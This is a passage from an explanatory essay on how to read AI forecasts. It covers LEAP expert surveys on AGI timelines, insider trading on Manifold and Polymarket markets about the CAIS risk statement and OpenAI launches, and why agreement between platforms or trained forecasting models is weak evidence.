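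The 13-year shift between the two surveys has several possible explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether experts were responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing the goal 15 to 25 years away. Framing also affects survey answers. In an earlier round, respondents gave much later dates when asked about specific occupations first.

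Asking the same people again rules out a change in who answers as the explanation for a shift in the average. LEAP had 264 experts and superforecasters rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts were modest, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by as much.

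LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. With that included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2058. Because the question is about a vote, the year also depends on how quickly panelists would recognize the technology once it arrived.

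The institute reported another LEAP figure as a 23% chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers discussing *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that panelists had not been asked for that probability. They had been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled this scenario. If every panelist expected 23% to say so, they could all be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the wording.

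A forecast given as a single year also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Prices that insiders moved

A few people already know the answers to some AI questions, and market prices on these questions can be very informative. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, with signatures from the heads of leading AI companies. Ten days before the statement appeared, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about it, opened markets on whether a well-recognized statement on AI risk would come out by the end of May, June or July.

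According to Manifold's later reconstruction of the May market, traders with no inside knowledge quickly pushed the price from its starting point of 50% to 10%. A well-known user who works on AI kept buying Yes, at first with bets of about 300 mana, or $3. These bets caused visible spikes because the market was thin, and other users pushed the price back each time. On May 23, another user saw the statement, its signatories and its release date, told two others, and all three bet heavily on Yes.

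CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, and he sold his Yes shares, which lowered the price even though he had learned nothing that made the statement less likely. Manifold declined to delete it. Some insiders then flooded the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the high price was only a prank. According to one trader, several insiders also agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying shares cheaply. Theorists had predicted that traders might withhold information in this way.

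The price stayed near 50% for days, although several traders were almost sure of the outcome. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading but uncertain about the date. The day before the release, he estimated a 55% chance of a May release, bet against it and lost. On May 30, the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, bought Yes at 10:06 and moved the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

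Several outsiders inferred from the trading, one to two weeks in advance, that a statement was coming. They learned more from who was buying, and from the existence of such a specific question, than from the percentage. A reader who saw only a 50% probability might have thought that nobody knew whether a statement was coming.

Real-money markets on product launches also show signs of possible insider trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as possible insider bets on events at OpenAI, including the release dates of the Sora video model and GPT-5. Thirteen wallets with no previous activity bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser, and all of them opened within 40 hours of the launch.

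Unusual Whales relied on clues such as the age of an account, its trading history and the size of its bets, so some of the flagged wallets may belong to lucky newcomers. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes *Wired*, confirms at least one case of insider trading at OpenAI. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026) reports a case at Google that was not about AI, in which the authorities say an employee made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for.

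Insider trading makes a price more accurate, but often only shortly before the event. Those 13 wallets had not yet bet on the browser market a month earlier, so anyone who checked it then would have seen a price without their information. Insider trading also can't improve forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because no employee knows the date. Without inside information, prices on AI questions may reflect only a few traders and very little money. A Manifold market on METR's measure of task length, *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, displayed 84% with what appear to be 16 traders and 522 mana, about $5.

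### When platforms agree

Readers often treat similar figures on several platforms as confirmation, which is reasonable only if the forecasters reached those figures separately. Many forecasters openly copy. An entrant in a 2026 contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten said he had skipped questions when he couldn't quickly find a prediction market to copy.

Traders also copy one another within a market. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* found that high-volume traders and automated wallets on Polymarket appear to follow the wallets most likely to belong to insiders. In military and defense markets, more than half of bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less succeeded, whereas at most about 35% should succeed at fair prices. Following such bets is profitable, but a dozen wallets that copy one insider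 add no evidence beyond what the insider knew, and they would also amplify a mistaken or deceptive bet.

Arbitrage can make platforms agree even when the traders have no opinion on the question. Suppose Polymarket and Kalshi both price an AI question at 20%, and someone pushes Polymarket to 30% to attract attention. A trader can now buy Yes on Kalshi for 20 cents and No on Polymarket for 70. The pair costs 90 cents and pays $1 whatever happens, provided both platforms resolve the question the same way. Such trades lower the price on Polymarket and raise it on Kalshi. If the two markets are equally deep, both settle at about 25%. The platforms agree again, but the push raised both prices, so Kalshi's price is not independent confirmation of Polymarket's.

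Developers can train forecasting programs to match market prices. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats these prices as the best available stand-in for true probabilities when it doesn't use actual outcomes. A program trained this way will tend to agree with the market even where the market is wrong, so its agreement doesn't show that the price is right.

Forecasters can answer independently if the organizer hides other people's answers. In one tournament, Metaculus hid professional forecasters' predictions from bots so that the bots couldn't copy them. Agreement between the two groups is therefore better evidence than agreement between two public prices, although both groups could still have looked at the same Polymarket page.
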